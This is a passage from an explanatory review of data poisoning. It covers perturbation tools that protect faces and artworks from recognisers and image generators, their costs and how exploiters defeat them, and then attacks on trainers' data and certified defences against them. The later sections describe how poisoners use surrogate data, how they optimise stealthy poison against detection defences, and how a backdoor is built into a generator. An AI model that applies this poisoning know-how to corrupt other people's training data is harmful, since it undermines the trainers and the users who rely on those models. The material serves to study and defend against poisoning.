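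With one decoy account, the recogniser failed more than 87% of the time as long as fewer than 31% of the user's photographs were clean, and more than 80% of the time when half were clean. But these figures are for a user who knows which network produces the exploiter's embeddings. When Shan and colleagues made decoys to work against four possible networks at once, the average failure rate was above 65% for the same range of clean photographs.

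### Decoys from other people

One user can run only a limited number of accounts. In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) proposed that many volunteers supply the decoys for someone whose clean photographs an exploiter already has.

They had face search services in mind. Such a service stores the embedding of every scraped photograph with a link to the profile it came from, and returns the nearest matches for each search, so it doesn't need to train a model on each person.

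Suppose embeddings are points on a line, and a new photograph of Alice falls at 0. Her protected photographs are at 10 and the nearest photograph of a stranger is at 4, so the search returns the stranger. If the service also holds one old, clean photograph of Alice at 0.5, the search returns Alice, even if she adds another hundred protected photographs at 10. A decoy at 0.3 under someone else's name would change the result, because it is closer to the new photograph than the clean one is.

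The example shows a weakness in an argument that Ben Zhao, another member of the Fawkes team, made in 2020. The head of Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of face photographs, had said that such tools came too late. According to UChicago News, Zhao replied that each user's protected photographs would eventually outnumber the old ones. That may help against a classifier that has to fit all of a person's photographs together, but a search for the nearest match can succeed with a single unprotected photograph.

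To make a decoy, a FoggySight volunteer perturbs their own photograph until its embedding is close to a chosen target. When all the volunteers aimed at the same photograph of the protected person, that person was still the nearest match in 80% to 90% of searches. This fell to about 20% when each volunteer aimed at a randomly chosen clean photograph of the person.

If the volunteers have access to the service's network, they need two to four decoys for every clean photograph. Without that access, they need many more. Against Microsoft's service, Evtimov and colleagues needed 36 decoys per clean photograph to bring identification below 10%, and the perturbations were more than 12 times as large. At that rate, someone with 100 clean photographs online would need 3,600 decoys from other people.

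The volunteers also risk being mistaken for the person they protect. If one of them supplies too many of that person's decoys, the service may name the volunteer whenever someone searches for the protected person, and a stalker or the police might then go after the volunteer. Evtimov and colleagues suggest spreading the decoys over many volunteers, which requires coordination. They tested the scheme on only 19 people. They describe it as a way to create doubt about who is in a picture, and warn that it is not enough for anyone who must avoid being found.

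### Keeping the photographs and waiting for a better model

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) object to every protection of this kind, however strong it is when the picture is posted. The owner has to choose a perturbation before the exploiter chooses a training method, and can't change it once the exploiter has copied the picture. The exploiter can switch methods at any time.

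Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game with many rounds. In each round, the owner posts new protected photographs and the exploiter adds them to its collection. If the exploiter eventually finds a method that resists all the perturbations used so far, it can train on the photographs it already has and ignore everything posted later. A better protection tool cannot help the owner then, because the old photographs show the same face. They cite evidence that a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at the age of 20 can still recognise that person at 30.

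The owner's perturbations must therefore defeat every method that anyone invents over many years, while the exploiter needs to succeed only once.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on the FaceScrub dataset with two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey. In each run, they protected all the training photographs of one of 530 celebrities, and the recogniser matched new, clean photographs of that person to the nearest training photograph. The error rates are averages over 20 celebrities.

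| Protection | Recogniser | Error for the protected person |
|---|---|---|
| None | WebFace, an older network | 8% |
| Fawkes or LowKey | WebFace | 55% to 77% |
| Fawkes or LowKey | WebFace, retrained on pairs from the tools | No higher than for the average person |
| Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M, the network it targets | 100% |
| Half Fawkes 0.3, half Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M | 6% |
| LowKey | CLIP, adapted to faces | 16% |

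The retrained network is a case of protection leakage. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the public tools to protect photographs of 265 other people, then trained the network to give the clean and protected versions the same name. An exploiter that makes the protected copies itself knows which ones they are, which answers another of Zhao's arguments, that Clearview could not learn from protected photographs because it would not know which ones were protected.

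The fifth row covers someone who changes tools. Fawkes 0.3 had almost no effect on Celeb1M, so photographs protected with it were about as useful to that recogniser as clean ones. Adding an equal number protected with the stronger version did not help. Once the exploiter has a model that a photograph's perturbation does not affect, that photograph counts as clean data, so an owner's protection ratio can fall even if nobody leaks a picture.

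The tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues are weaker evidence than they claim that a trainer can defeat these tools by waiting for newer networks. MagFace, a face recognition network they present as a later development that defeats Fawkes, came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0. CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The tools' perturbations did not carry over to some networks that already existed. The adapted CLIP resisted LowKey fairly well, but its error of 16% was about twice its error on unprotected people.

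A separate experiment gives better evidence about how long perturbations keep working. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues perturbed ImageNet pictures to fool four networks that were available in 2015, then tried them on later networks. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the perturbed pictures correctly, compared with 76% of the clean ones. A network from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, compared with 83%. The improvement was uneven, and the experiment tested finished models on the pictures rather than training models on them. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that a perturbation made today will work for decades.

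An exploiter who has old, clean photographs of a person does not have to wait for a way around the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unprotected picture was enough to break the protection they tested. They also point out that an exploiter could use only photographs posted before the first of these tools appeared, which would exclude both protected photographs and FoggySight's decoys. This would also exclude anyone who first appeared online later, so the objection is strongest for people who already had photographs online by 2020.

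The Fawkes team has accepted much of this. Shan and colleagues wrote in their original paper that Fawkes was not future-proof. *SoK* (2021), a survey by members of the same team of tools against face recognition, agrees that a modern system needs only one clean picture to recognise a person. It recommends that developers test their tools against exploiters who hold both protected and unprotected photographs, and that platforms organise group protection like FoggySight's and do more to prevent scraping.

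The two groups disagree about whether an imperfect tool is worth having. The Fawkes team wants to give individuals some power to resist, and sees the tool as one measure among several. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think it may leave people worse off, because someone who would otherwise have posted nothing may trust the tool and post their face. They see legislation as the only real remedy. Their warning is sound for someone still deciding whether to post, but the tool does little harm to someone who would have posted the photographs anyway.

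### Portraits in image generators

Someone who wants fake pictures of a person can fine-tune an image generator on a few real photographs. In DreamBooth, a widely used method, they pair the photographs with an invented word such as "sks" and ask the generator for "a photo of sks person".

*Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) perturbs a person's photographs so that a generator fine-tuned on them makes large errors when it removes noise from the person's clean photographs. The owner solves the usual nested optimisation problem, but with a different loss.

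*Anti-DreamBooth* tested cases where the exploiter had four photographs of a person, of which one, two or three were clean and the rest protected. The protection still worked with two clean photographs but was weaker with three. The paper suggests that such mixtures would not occur if all social media companies used the system, with support from lawmakers. That could prevent new leaks, but it would not remove photographs that exploiters already have.

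Later work mostly addressed other problems. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, describes how MetaCloak used several surrogate models to make protection work on more generators, and how a later version took JPEG compression into account. *Location Matters* (2026) tests a current method on mixtures of clean and protected pictures, measuring how often a face detector finds no face in the fine-tuned generator's output. The last column below is calculated by assuming that each picture succeeds or fails independently.

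| Share of photographs protected | Pictures with no detectable face | Chance that at least one of ten has a face |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 52% |
| 75% | 88% | 72% |
| 50% | 69% | 98% |

*Location Matters* concludes that the protection remains effective when 50% of the photographs are protected. It also reports that the method did better with 25% protected than protections designed for picture quality did with all of them protected. Those protections left at most 2% of pictures without a face.

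The last column suggests more caution, because someone making a fake needs only one good picture and can generate as many as they like. But a detectable face may not look like the right person. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) uses a more informative score, which multiplies the share of generated pictures that contain a face by how closely those faces match the person. However, every training picture in its tests was protected.

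### Why a few clean pictures matter more in fine-tuning

A classifier trained from scratch has to learn what animals and vehicles look like from its training images, so it needs many clean ones. An image generator has already learned from its developer's enormous image collection how to draw faces, so fine-tuning only has to add what is particular to one person, and a clear photograph shows most of that. Two leaked photographs would hardly affect the classifier, but they make up half of a four-photograph fine-tuning set.

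Protecting half of a person's photographs still visibly damages a generator's output, possibly because generators and classifiers receive different inputs. A classifier trained on a mixture of clean and protected images can still classify a clean test image by its content, but a generator receives only the words "a photo of sks person". The exploiter has paired those words with both clean and protected photographs, so the prompt doesn't specify which kind to imitate.

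If this explanation is right, the exploiter does better by leaving the protected photographs out. With four pictures, a person can easily check each one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fragile by Design* that protections such as Anti-DreamBooth often leave visible patterns or stripes. A mixture test therefore represents an exploiter who doesn't sort the photographs. The owner's bigger concern is what a generator can learn from the clean ones alone.

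Recent work also shows that the exploiter may not need clean photographs. Chen and colleagues passed protected photographs through a simple filter, which let a generator reproduce the person's face again and defeated every protection they tested. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes EditorClean, a purifier that brought DreamBooth results on 19 kinds of subject close to those from clean pictures.

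### An artist's older works

An artist with a public portfolio has much the same problem as a person with old photographs online. An imitator can fine-tune a generator on the unprotected works and ignore those the artist has since protected with Glaze or a similar program. The old works can also help the imitator strip the protection from new ones. BridgePure needed only five or ten unprotected paintings for this, and LightShed does not need any by the same artist.

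There seems to be no artwork test comparable to the portrait one that mixed clean and protected images. *Fast and Strong Image Protection* covers artworks as well as faces, but again with every picture protected. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, the purification method EditorClean largely restored the ability to imitate three artists' styles without using clean originals. Published results therefore don't show how many protected works an artist would need to offset a given number of old, unprotected ones.

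Glaze pushes a work towards another style by altering only the features that concern style, as *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024) explains. The results for portraits may therefore be a poor guide to artworks. A generator fine-tuned on a mixture of unprotected old works and Glazed new ones might learn the real style, the false one, or a blend of both.

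Artists have one advantage over people who want to hide their faces, because a style can change. A generator trained on an artist's old paintings learns the old style. If the artist adopts a new style and protects every work from then on, the protection ratio for the new style starts at 100%. How much this helps depends on how different the new work is and whether the protection withstands purification.

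### Protecting the generator instead of the pictures

*PersGuard* (2025) avoids the problem of old pictures by building the protection into the generator. The protector trains the generator so that later fine-tuning on a protected subject fails, while fine-tuning on other subjects works almost as well as before. This *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular kind of input, depends on the subject's general appearance rather than on perturbations in particular photographs. In the strictest test, the protector had no access to the exploiter's pictures, as would be the case for someone whose old photographs are in an unknown collection.

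The protection worked on several generators of the Stable Diffusion type, even when the exploiter didn't use ordinary DreamBooth. However, the company that publishes a generator has to agree to install the protection, and someone has to tell the company whom to protect. The protection also applies only to generators released with the backdoor. Exploiters already have copies of generators without it and can fine-tune those on a person's old photographs.

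## What does stronger protection cost the owner?

Stronger protection makes the pictures look worse, and generating the perturbations takes more computing. The protection also has to cover a large part of the exploiter's data, and it stops even people whom the owner would happily allow to train on the pictures from learning from them.

### Visible changes

Parameter matching, which steers the exploiter's model towards a deliberately bad one, works on mixtures of poisoned and clean data only when it changes the images heavily. Yu and Sakuma tested three perturbation budgets on four datasets, with the owner using proxy clean data. The table gives the exploiter's accuracy.

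| Dataset | Unprotected | 40% protected, 8/255 | 16/255 | 25/255 | 80% protected, 8/255 | 16/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.1 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 82.7 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 72.0 | 90.9 | 78.0 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 75.3 | 71.8 | 61.0 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 36.4 |
| ImageNet subset | 62.1 | 61.5 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 59.9 | 50.2 | 37.3 |

An owner who supplies less of the exploiter's data has to change each picture more. Doubling the maximum change per pixel from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the exploiter's accuracy by about 10 to 16 points when 80% of the data was protected, but by only one to four points when 40% was.

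Part of every fall in accuracy comes from the exploiter having fewer clean images. Subtracting the approximate clean-only baselines for CIFAR-10, which come from other researchers' experiments, better shows what each budget achieves. A positive number means the protected images helped the exploiter.

| Protection ratio | 8/255 | 16/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +2.5 | +1.3 | −17.8 |
| 60% | +7.0 | −0.4 | −20.2 |
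| 80% | +8 to +22 | −5 to +9 | −9 to −22 |

At 8/255, images protected by parameter matching seem to be useful training data. At 16/255 they add roughly nothing, and they clearly harm the model only at 25/255. The baselines are rough, so small gaps mean little. Still, an owner who insists on invisible changes would probably do better with a shortcut method such as PIL. With 80% of the images protected by PIL, the exploiter gained only about three points over its clean-only baseline.

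A budget of 25/255 lets the owner brighten or darken a pixel by almost a tenth of the full range. Two neighbouring pixels that had the same value can end up 50 levels apart. In a clear sky or on a cheek, this would probably look like grain or blotches.

A standard measure of such damage is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If $r$ is the typical change to a pixel (the root of the average squared change), then

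$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r}\ \text{decibels}.$$

If every pixel changed by the full budget, the PSNR would be 30.1 decibels at 8/255, 24.0 at 16/255 and 20.2 at 25/255. Real perturbations score somewhat higher because they don't use the full budget everywhere. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 30 decibels as a sign of high quality, and PIL reaches 30.2. Of the cases they measured, the original version of CUDA is the closest to 25/255. It changes pixels by about 22/255 on average and scores 18.8, and they describe the changes as noticeable. CUDA blurs pictures, so parameter matching would look different, but similar damage is hard to reconcile with Yu and Sakuma calling their perturbations imperceptible.

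### How much of the exploiter's data the owner has to supply

At a protection ratio of $\alpha$, the exploiter holds $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ clean images for every protected one, which is 0.25 at 80%, 1.5 at 40%, and 4 at 20%. An owner who publishes 100,000 protected images therefore reaches a ratio of 40% against an exploiter with 150,000 clean images, but only 20% against one with 400,000. At 20%, even a perturbation budget of 25/255 left the exploiter's model with 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

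Yu and Sakuma argue that a 40% ratio is a reasonable requirement, because an exploiter could push it lower only by finding more clean images than the protected dataset contains. They consider this impractical, and add that an exploiter who could do it would not need the protected dataset.

A trainer can practically collect enough clean pictures of common things to dilute a protected dataset, contrary to the claim that this is impractical. If the owner protects 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10, adding 75,000 clean ones reduces the protected share to 40%, and that many ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles are easy to scrape. CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. An owner would have to supply 160 million of those to reach 40%, which only a large platform could do.

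The claim is more convincing for rare material. If a hospital publishes 5,000 protected scans of an unusual disease, an exploiter may well be unable to find 7,500 clean ones. But the hospital then has the same difficulty finding proxy clean data.

An owner in that position can set aside some of its own images as proxy data instead, but it then has fewer protected images to publish. Suppose an owner has 100,000 images and the exploiter has 50,000 clean ones. If the owner protected and published all 100,000, they would make up 67% of the combined data. If it set half aside, the published images would make up only 50%. The owner might avoid this loss by running the method twice and swapping the two halves, which would double the computation.

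Yu and Sakuma are right that an exploiter with plenty of similar clean data could ignore the protected dataset, but this also means the owner cannot harm such an exploiter much.

Platforms also have a coverage problem if protection is voluntary. Suppose one platform supplies half of the exploiter's pictures and the rest are clean. For 40% of all the exploiter's pictures to be perturbed, 80% of those from the platform must be. If users protect only 40% of their uploads, the overall share is 20%. The platform would probably have to protect every upload by default, which would add visible noise to the pictures of users who never asked for protection.

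### Computing time

Liu and colleagues timed how long several methods took to protect the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 on one type of graphics processor, the Nvidia RTX A6000. The last column repeats the exploiter's accuracy when 90% of its images are protected.

| Method | Time in seconds | Time in larger units | Accuracy with 90% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | 2.5 | – | 74.30 |
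| PIL | 40.5 | – | 76.97 |
| Error-minimising noise | 1,650 | 28 minutes | 70.37 |
| Autoregressive perturbations | 15,230 | 4.2 hours | 79.55 |
| SEP | 26,780 | 7.4 hours | 82.47 |
| Targeted adversarial poisons | 40,140 | 11.2 hours | 80.40 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 54,460 | 15.1 hours | 74.86 |

Slower methods do not protect better when poisoned data is mixed with clean data. Random clusters take 2.5 seconds and robust error-minimising noise takes 15 hours, but both leave the exploiter with about the same accuracy.

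The extra hours add some resistance to adversarial training. When the exploiter trained with perturbations of 2/255 on fully protected data, robust error-minimising noise held accuracy to 29.01%, while the other methods allowed between 69.65% and 87.04%. The advantage disappeared at 8/255, where the exploiter reached 82.67%.

Two newer methods fall between the extremes. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports about 21 minutes for CIFAR-10. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports 3.6 hours for the same dataset and about 45 hours for a subset of ImageNet, whose images are much larger.

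A few hours is no obstacle for someone who protects one dataset once, but processing time matters much more to a platform. Robust error-minimising noise takes about 1.1 seconds per image, so a platform that receives ten million pictures a day would need about 126 processors running continuously, even if every picture were as small as those in CIFAR-10. At PIL's rate, a single processor would finish a day's pictures in a little over two hours.

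We can estimate the compute required for parameter matching from its steps. The unit is one ordinary training pass over the owner's images, and we assume that each batch of those images comes with a batch of proxy images of the same size.

- The two simulated training steps, one with correct labels and one with wrong ones, each process both batches. Over the whole dataset they cost about 4 units.
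- Each update to the perturbations calculates a gradient on the protected images and then differentiates it again with respect to the pixels. This costs perhaps 3 units.
- With $J$ updates per step, one pass of parameter matching costs about $4+3J$ units. That is 7 units with one update and 34 with ten.

A run of 100 passes would then take as much compute as 700 to 3,400 ordinary passes through the small surrogate network. Targeted adversarial poisons take 250 gradient steps per image through a ResNet-18, which accounts for most of their 11 hours. If the small network needs a tenth as much compute per pass, parameter matching would take roughly 3 to 15 hours on the same processor. The number of updates, the length of the run and the relative compute of the networks are guesses, so the estimate shows only that the owner should expect to wait hours.

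Liu and colleagues call it a practical victory if 40 seconds of the owner's computing forces the exploiter into adversarial training. The version they tested makes seven attempts to fool the model before each training step, so it needs about eight times as much computing as ordinary training. But an exploiter who wants to save money can instead compress the pictures as JPEG files, which takes almost no computing and, at the strongest setting, brought accuracy under PIL to 76.71%.

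### An exploiter who trains twice

An exploiter who knows which of its images are clean can train one model on those alone and another on everything, test both on clean images and keep the better one. If $C$ is the clean-only baseline and $M$ is the accuracy from training on the mixture, the exploiter ends up with

$$\max(C,M).$$

The table applies this to results on CIFAR-10. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues.

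| Protection | Clean images alone | Mixture | Exploiter keeps | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised Bayes error, 50% | 91.16 | 69.68 | Clean-only model | 91.16 |
| Error-minimising noise, 50% | 88.59 | 89.45 | Mixture model | 89.45 |
| Error-minimising noise, 70% | 85.25 | 82.99 | Clean-only model | 85.25 |
| PIL, 90% | 68.78 | 74.81 | Mixture model | 74.81 |

The raised Bayes error lowered the accuracy of the model trained on the mixture by more than 21 points, but an exploiter who compares the models can keep the clean-only one, with its accuracy of 91.16%. The exploiter would have had the same accuracy if the protection had only made the images useless. The owner can't push this exploiter below the clean-only baseline, so lowering the mixture model's accuracy beyond that point gives no extra protection.

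This makes a budget of 25/255 hard to justify. The owner accepts visibly worse pictures to harm the exploiter's model, and the exploiter can undo the harm with one extra training run. FUSE keeps the exploiter's model close to the same baseline with changes of 8/255.

### When harm gains more than uselessness

Harm still counts against exploiters who do not compare. Suppose that an exploiter would reach 75% with its clean images alone and 60% with the mixture. If nine exploiters in ten make the comparison, their average accuracy is

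$$0.9\times75+0.1\times60=73.5\%.$$

Useless data would leave all of them at 75%, so the 15 points of harm lower the average by 1.5 points. If nobody compares, the average falls by the full 15.

An exploiter that knows which source each picture came from could train a model on each source and compare the models to find the protected source. It can't do this if the sources were already shuffled together when it downloaded them, with no record of where each picture came from. Splitting such a collection at random doesn't help, because if 80% of the pictures are protected, about 80% of each part will be too.

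Shuffling can also hide the damage. If the exploiter takes its test images from the same collection, most of them carry perturbations too, and a model that has learned the perturbations will classify those correctly. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on images protected with PIL recognised the perturbation on new pictures 96.36% of the time. Suppose that a model gets 95% of protected test images right but only 60% of clean ones. On a test set that is 80% protected, it scores

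$$0.8\times95+0.2\times60=88\%.$$

The exploiter would think its model was good until people used it on ordinary photographs. An owner who wants to do harm therefore gains most when the exploiter has no test set that it knows is clean.

The cost of the comparison is a weaker obstacle. If the exploiter trains both models for the same number of passes, the clean-only run costs $1-\alpha$ times as much as the run on the mixture. The comparison therefore adds 20% to the training cost at a ratio $\alpha$ of 80%, and 60% at a ratio of 40%. This could deter a developer whose training run costs millions, though such a developer could make the comparison on a smaller model first. The comparison is harder when the data comes from many sources. Testing every combination of 20 sources would take more than a million runs, so the exploiter would have to test each source separately.

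An owner might instead aim for damage too small to measure, but would gain little. With 1,000 test images and accuracies near 90%, chance alone moves the measured gap between two models by about 1.3 points if their errors are independent. Suppose the protected data lowers the accuracy of the exploiter's model by one point. The exploiter will then pick the worse model about 23% of the time, for an average loss of 0.23 points. This is about the most the owner can achieve, because the exploiter would notice greater damage more often, and smaller damage would lower accuracy less.

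### What permitted users lose

The perturbations affect everyone who trains on the published pictures. Yu and Sakuma point out that researchers and organisations often release datasets for particular academic purposes. If they protect such a release, the intended academic users will get the same useless model as an exploiter. A protection designed to do harm is worse for these users, because it also spoils what they could have learned from their own clean data. A student who downloads a shuffled collection in good faith may not find out why the model fails.

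Ye and Wang, in *Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024), try to make pictures that one chosen network can learn from and others cannot. The owner fixes the authorised network's architecture and its starting parameters. Because training moves the parameters along the gradient, a network that starts from the same place and receives nearly the same gradients should end up in nearly the same place. Ye and Wang therefore record the authorised network at several points $\theta_t$ in its training on the original pictures, then choose perturbations that minimise

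$$\mathbb{E}_{t,(x,y)}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(f_{\theta_t}(x),y),\ \nabla_\theta\ell(f_{\theta_t}(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big].$$

The expression is zero when the original and perturbed pictures produce gradients in exactly the same direction for the authorised network. Other networks take on different parameter values during training, and at those values the two gradients need not align.

Two more terms keep other networks from learning. One uses CLIP to move each picture's features away from the original's and towards the description of an unrelated class. The other counters *distillation*, in which an exploiter trains its own network to copy the authorised network's answers. A generator network produces the perturbations within a budget of about 10/255.

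Ye and Wang tested this on fully protected CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the authorised network.

| Network | Original images | Protected images | Protected images, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised ResNet-18 | 95.05 | 93.89 | – |
| ResNet-18 with other starting parameters | 95.05 | 26.12 | 35.23 |
| Plain convolutional network | 86.57 | 26.46 | 32.08 |
| 20-layer ResNet | 92.28 | 30.63 | 37.22 |
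| 32-layer ResNet | 93.04 | 36.08 | 47.59 |

The authorised user loses just over one point of accuracy, while a network with the same architecture but different starting parameters loses 69 points. Without the term against distillation, copying the authorised network's answers brings accuracy back to between 69.08% and 87.10%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the authorised user loses about 3.5 points.

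The starting parameters work like a password, but Ye and Wang don't treat them as secret. They assume that exploiters may have the authorised network, and test only whether exploiters could use it to teach a different network. An exploiter who has the starting parameters can train the authorised network and should reach the same 93.89%, and one who has the finished network doesn't need to train anything. This undermines one use that Ye and Wang propose, publishing protected data alongside research code, because others can reproduce the work only if the researchers also publish the starting parameters.

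The permitted user also loses a good deal of freedom. They can't choose a newer architecture or start from a pretrained model. If they add their own data, the network will leave the training path along which the owner matched the gradients, and the protected pictures may stop being useful. The experiments don't include an exploiter with extra clean data, and the method doesn't simulate one.

Each additional permitted user also weakens the protection. When Ye and Wang authorised two networks, both stayed above 93% accuracy, but the plain convolutional network's accuracy rose from 26.46% to 43.28%. Distillation raised it to 53.60%.

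An owner who knows its permitted users can usually do better by sending them the clean originals encrypted. Those users lose no accuracy and can train any model they like. But the owner must trust all of them to keep the files safe, because an exploiter who obtains a copy gets the clean pictures and can also pair them with the published versions to train a purifier.

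## What if the poisoner is the attacker and knows only part of the training data?

In the better-known kind of data poisoning, the party training the model (the *trainer*) has done nothing wrong and wants a sound model. An outsider (the *attacker*) slips harmful items into the trainer's data, which might be loan records collected by a bank or web pages gathered by a company.

Like a data owner who protects pictures, this attacker supplies only a minority of the training set and may not be able to see the rest. The attacker usually controls a much smaller share than the data owner does, but it can often invent items and label them as it likes, while the data owner has to keep its pictures recognisable and correctly labelled.

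*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, sorts attacks by goal. An *indiscriminate* attack lowers accuracy across ordinary inputs, as protective perturbations are meant to do. A *targeted* attack makes the model misclassify particular items, such as the single parrot in MetaPoison. A *backdoor* attack makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a *trigger*, such as a small sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a sentence.

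### How much the attacker knows

An attacker with *full knowledge* has the clean training data, the model and the training method, so it can simulate the trainer exactly and optimise the poison against the result.

With *partial knowledge*, the attacker substitutes something similar for whatever it lacks:

1. It collects a surrogate dataset, meaning data of the same kind as the trainer's.
2. It trains a surrogate model on that data.
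3. It optimises the poison against the surrogate as if it were the real model.
4. It inserts the poison into the real training set and relies on the effect carrying over.

An owner who uses proxy clean data to imitate an exploiter is doing much the same thing.

An attacker with *no knowledge* of the clean data may still be able to query a trained model and adjust the poison based on its outputs. Cinà and colleagues found that researchers had seldom used this method and had mostly used surrogate models. The attacker can also choose poison that works whatever the clean data contains.

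*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, StatP, in which the attacker knows only a few summary statistics of the training data. StatP targets linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price, from features such as floor area. The attacker estimates how the features are distributed and draws random items from that distribution. The attacker then pushes every feature to the end of its allowed range, asks the model for a prediction, and labels the item with the extreme value opposite to that prediction. For example, a huge house that the model values highly enters the training set at the lowest possible price. A trainer can easily find and reject such items.

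### Can the trainer rely on secrecy?

Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume that the attacker sees all the clean data and knows the trainer's algorithm before choosing the poison. They admit this may seem generous to the attacker, but they make the assumption because security researchers widely consider relying on secrecy poor practice, and because a determined attacker can often work out a system's details from outside.

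Assuming that the attacker knows all the training data also makes a guarantee more useful. Such an attacker can insert anything that a less informed one could, so a limit on the damage they can do also applies to less informed attackers. A defence tested only against poorly informed attackers may fail if the training data leaks.

Secrecy can still make an attack harder, though data that leaks can't be made secret again. An attacker who has to use surrogates may choose bad ones. Yu and Sakuma found this problem among data owners, whose perturbations had little effect on some networks when they picked the wrong surrogate. A hospital that keeps its records private therefore gains some protection. A company that trains on public web pages gains much less, because the attacker can read the same pages.

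A trainer might instead hide how it checks its data for poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the training data, the features, the model and the trainer's objective, but not the defence. They call this limited knowledge, but the attacker knew all the clean data, so the test doesn't measure the effect of hiding the data.

The attacker chooses a set of poisoned items $D_p$ to maximise

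$$\alpha\,E(D_p)-(1-\alpha)\,R(D_p).$$

$E$ is the trained model's error on clean data and $R$ is the risk of detection, both rescaled so that neither dominates. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, for an attacker who cares only about staying hidden, to 1, for one who cares only about damage. The risk is lowest for poisoned items about one standard deviation above or below the line that fits the clean data, where many clean items also lie.

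The researchers tried three defences on linear models, using data on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use:

- TRIM keeps the items that the model fits best, retrains on those, and repeats.
- Huber regression gives large errors less weight.
- SEVER removes items whose gradients stand out from the rest.

Against the stealthiest attack, with $\alpha=0.1$, most of these defences made the model's errors larger than they would have been with no defence. In an artificial example of how this can happen, TRIM discarded several genuine items and none of the poisoned ones, because the poison lay close to the clean data. Results with neural networks were no better overall.

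This is stronger evidence against the defences than for the attack. On an undefended model, the errors shrank as the attacker gave more weight to staying hidden. The tests also included attackers who supplied a large share of the training data, sometimes more than a quarter. An attacker could plausibly control that much of the data from a network of identical sensors with the same security flaw, but few outsiders could supply that much of a large dataset.

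Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which rejects items that lie too far from the model's prediction. The permitted distance grows with the model's uncertainty, and the trainer doesn't need to guess how much poison there is. BayesClean did better than most of the alternatives when poison made up more than 20% to 30% of the data. However, it has only been tested empirically, and there is no proof that it would stop a cleverer attack. SEVER has a proven guarantee, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that its assumptions rarely hold when attackers try to avoid detection.

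### Guarantees against a fully informed attacker

Some defences limit the effect of each poisoned item, and the limit holds whatever the attacker knows. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes one such defence, Deep Partition Aggregation. A fixed rule assigns every training item to one of $k$ parts, based only on the item itself. The trainer trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new input.

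An inserted item lands in a single part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the result stays the same as long as the number of inserted and removed items is no more than

$$\frac{v_1-v_2-1}{2}.$$

The formula divides by two because one changed vote can lower the winner's count by one and raise the runner-up's by one. It subtracts one to allow for ties.

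Suppose a trainer divides 50,000 images into 250 parts of 200. For a new photograph, 150 models vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and 40 vote for something else. The formula gives 44.5, so 44 poisoned images can't change the answer. Even if all 44 affected models switched from "cat" to "dog", "cat" would still win by 106 votes to 104. This limit holds even if the attacker knows every image, every model and the rule that assigns images to parts, because it already assumes that each affected model votes in the most harmful way.

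Each model learns from only 200 images, so it makes far more mistakes than a model trained on all 50,000. Splitting the data into fewer parts makes the models more accurate but leaves a smaller margin of votes. The guarantee is only that the poison won't change the answer, which may have been wrong to begin with. And 44 images are less than 0.1% of the training set, so the guarantee doesn't protect against a party that supplies 40% of it.

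Steinhardt and colleagues put a limit on overall damage instead. Their trainer discards outliers and then fits a linear classifier. Because a loss is never negative, the total loss on clean and poisoned items together is at least as large as the loss on the clean ones. They therefore look for the poison that keeps this total as high as possible after the trainer has fitted the model:

$$\max_{D_p}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\Big].$$

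Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $n$ is the number of clean items, and $D_p$ may contain only items that would not be removed as outliers. The result is an approximate upper limit on the model's loss on new data. It relies on the assumptions that the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that discarding outliers hardly changes what it learns from the clean items.

The possible damage varies greatly between datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues tested attacks on two image tasks, telling ones from sevens and dogs from fish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%, even when the poison amounted to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, a small amount of poison raised the error considerably. Reviews contain thousands of words that have little to do with the verdict, which gives the attacker more room to build harmful items that do not look like outliers.

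These experiments gave the trainer the true average of each class, which no real trainer would have. When the trainer calculated the averages from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them and get more harmful items past the check. The error on ones and sevens then rose well above the limit calculated for a trainer that knew the true averages.

### The lethal dose conjecture
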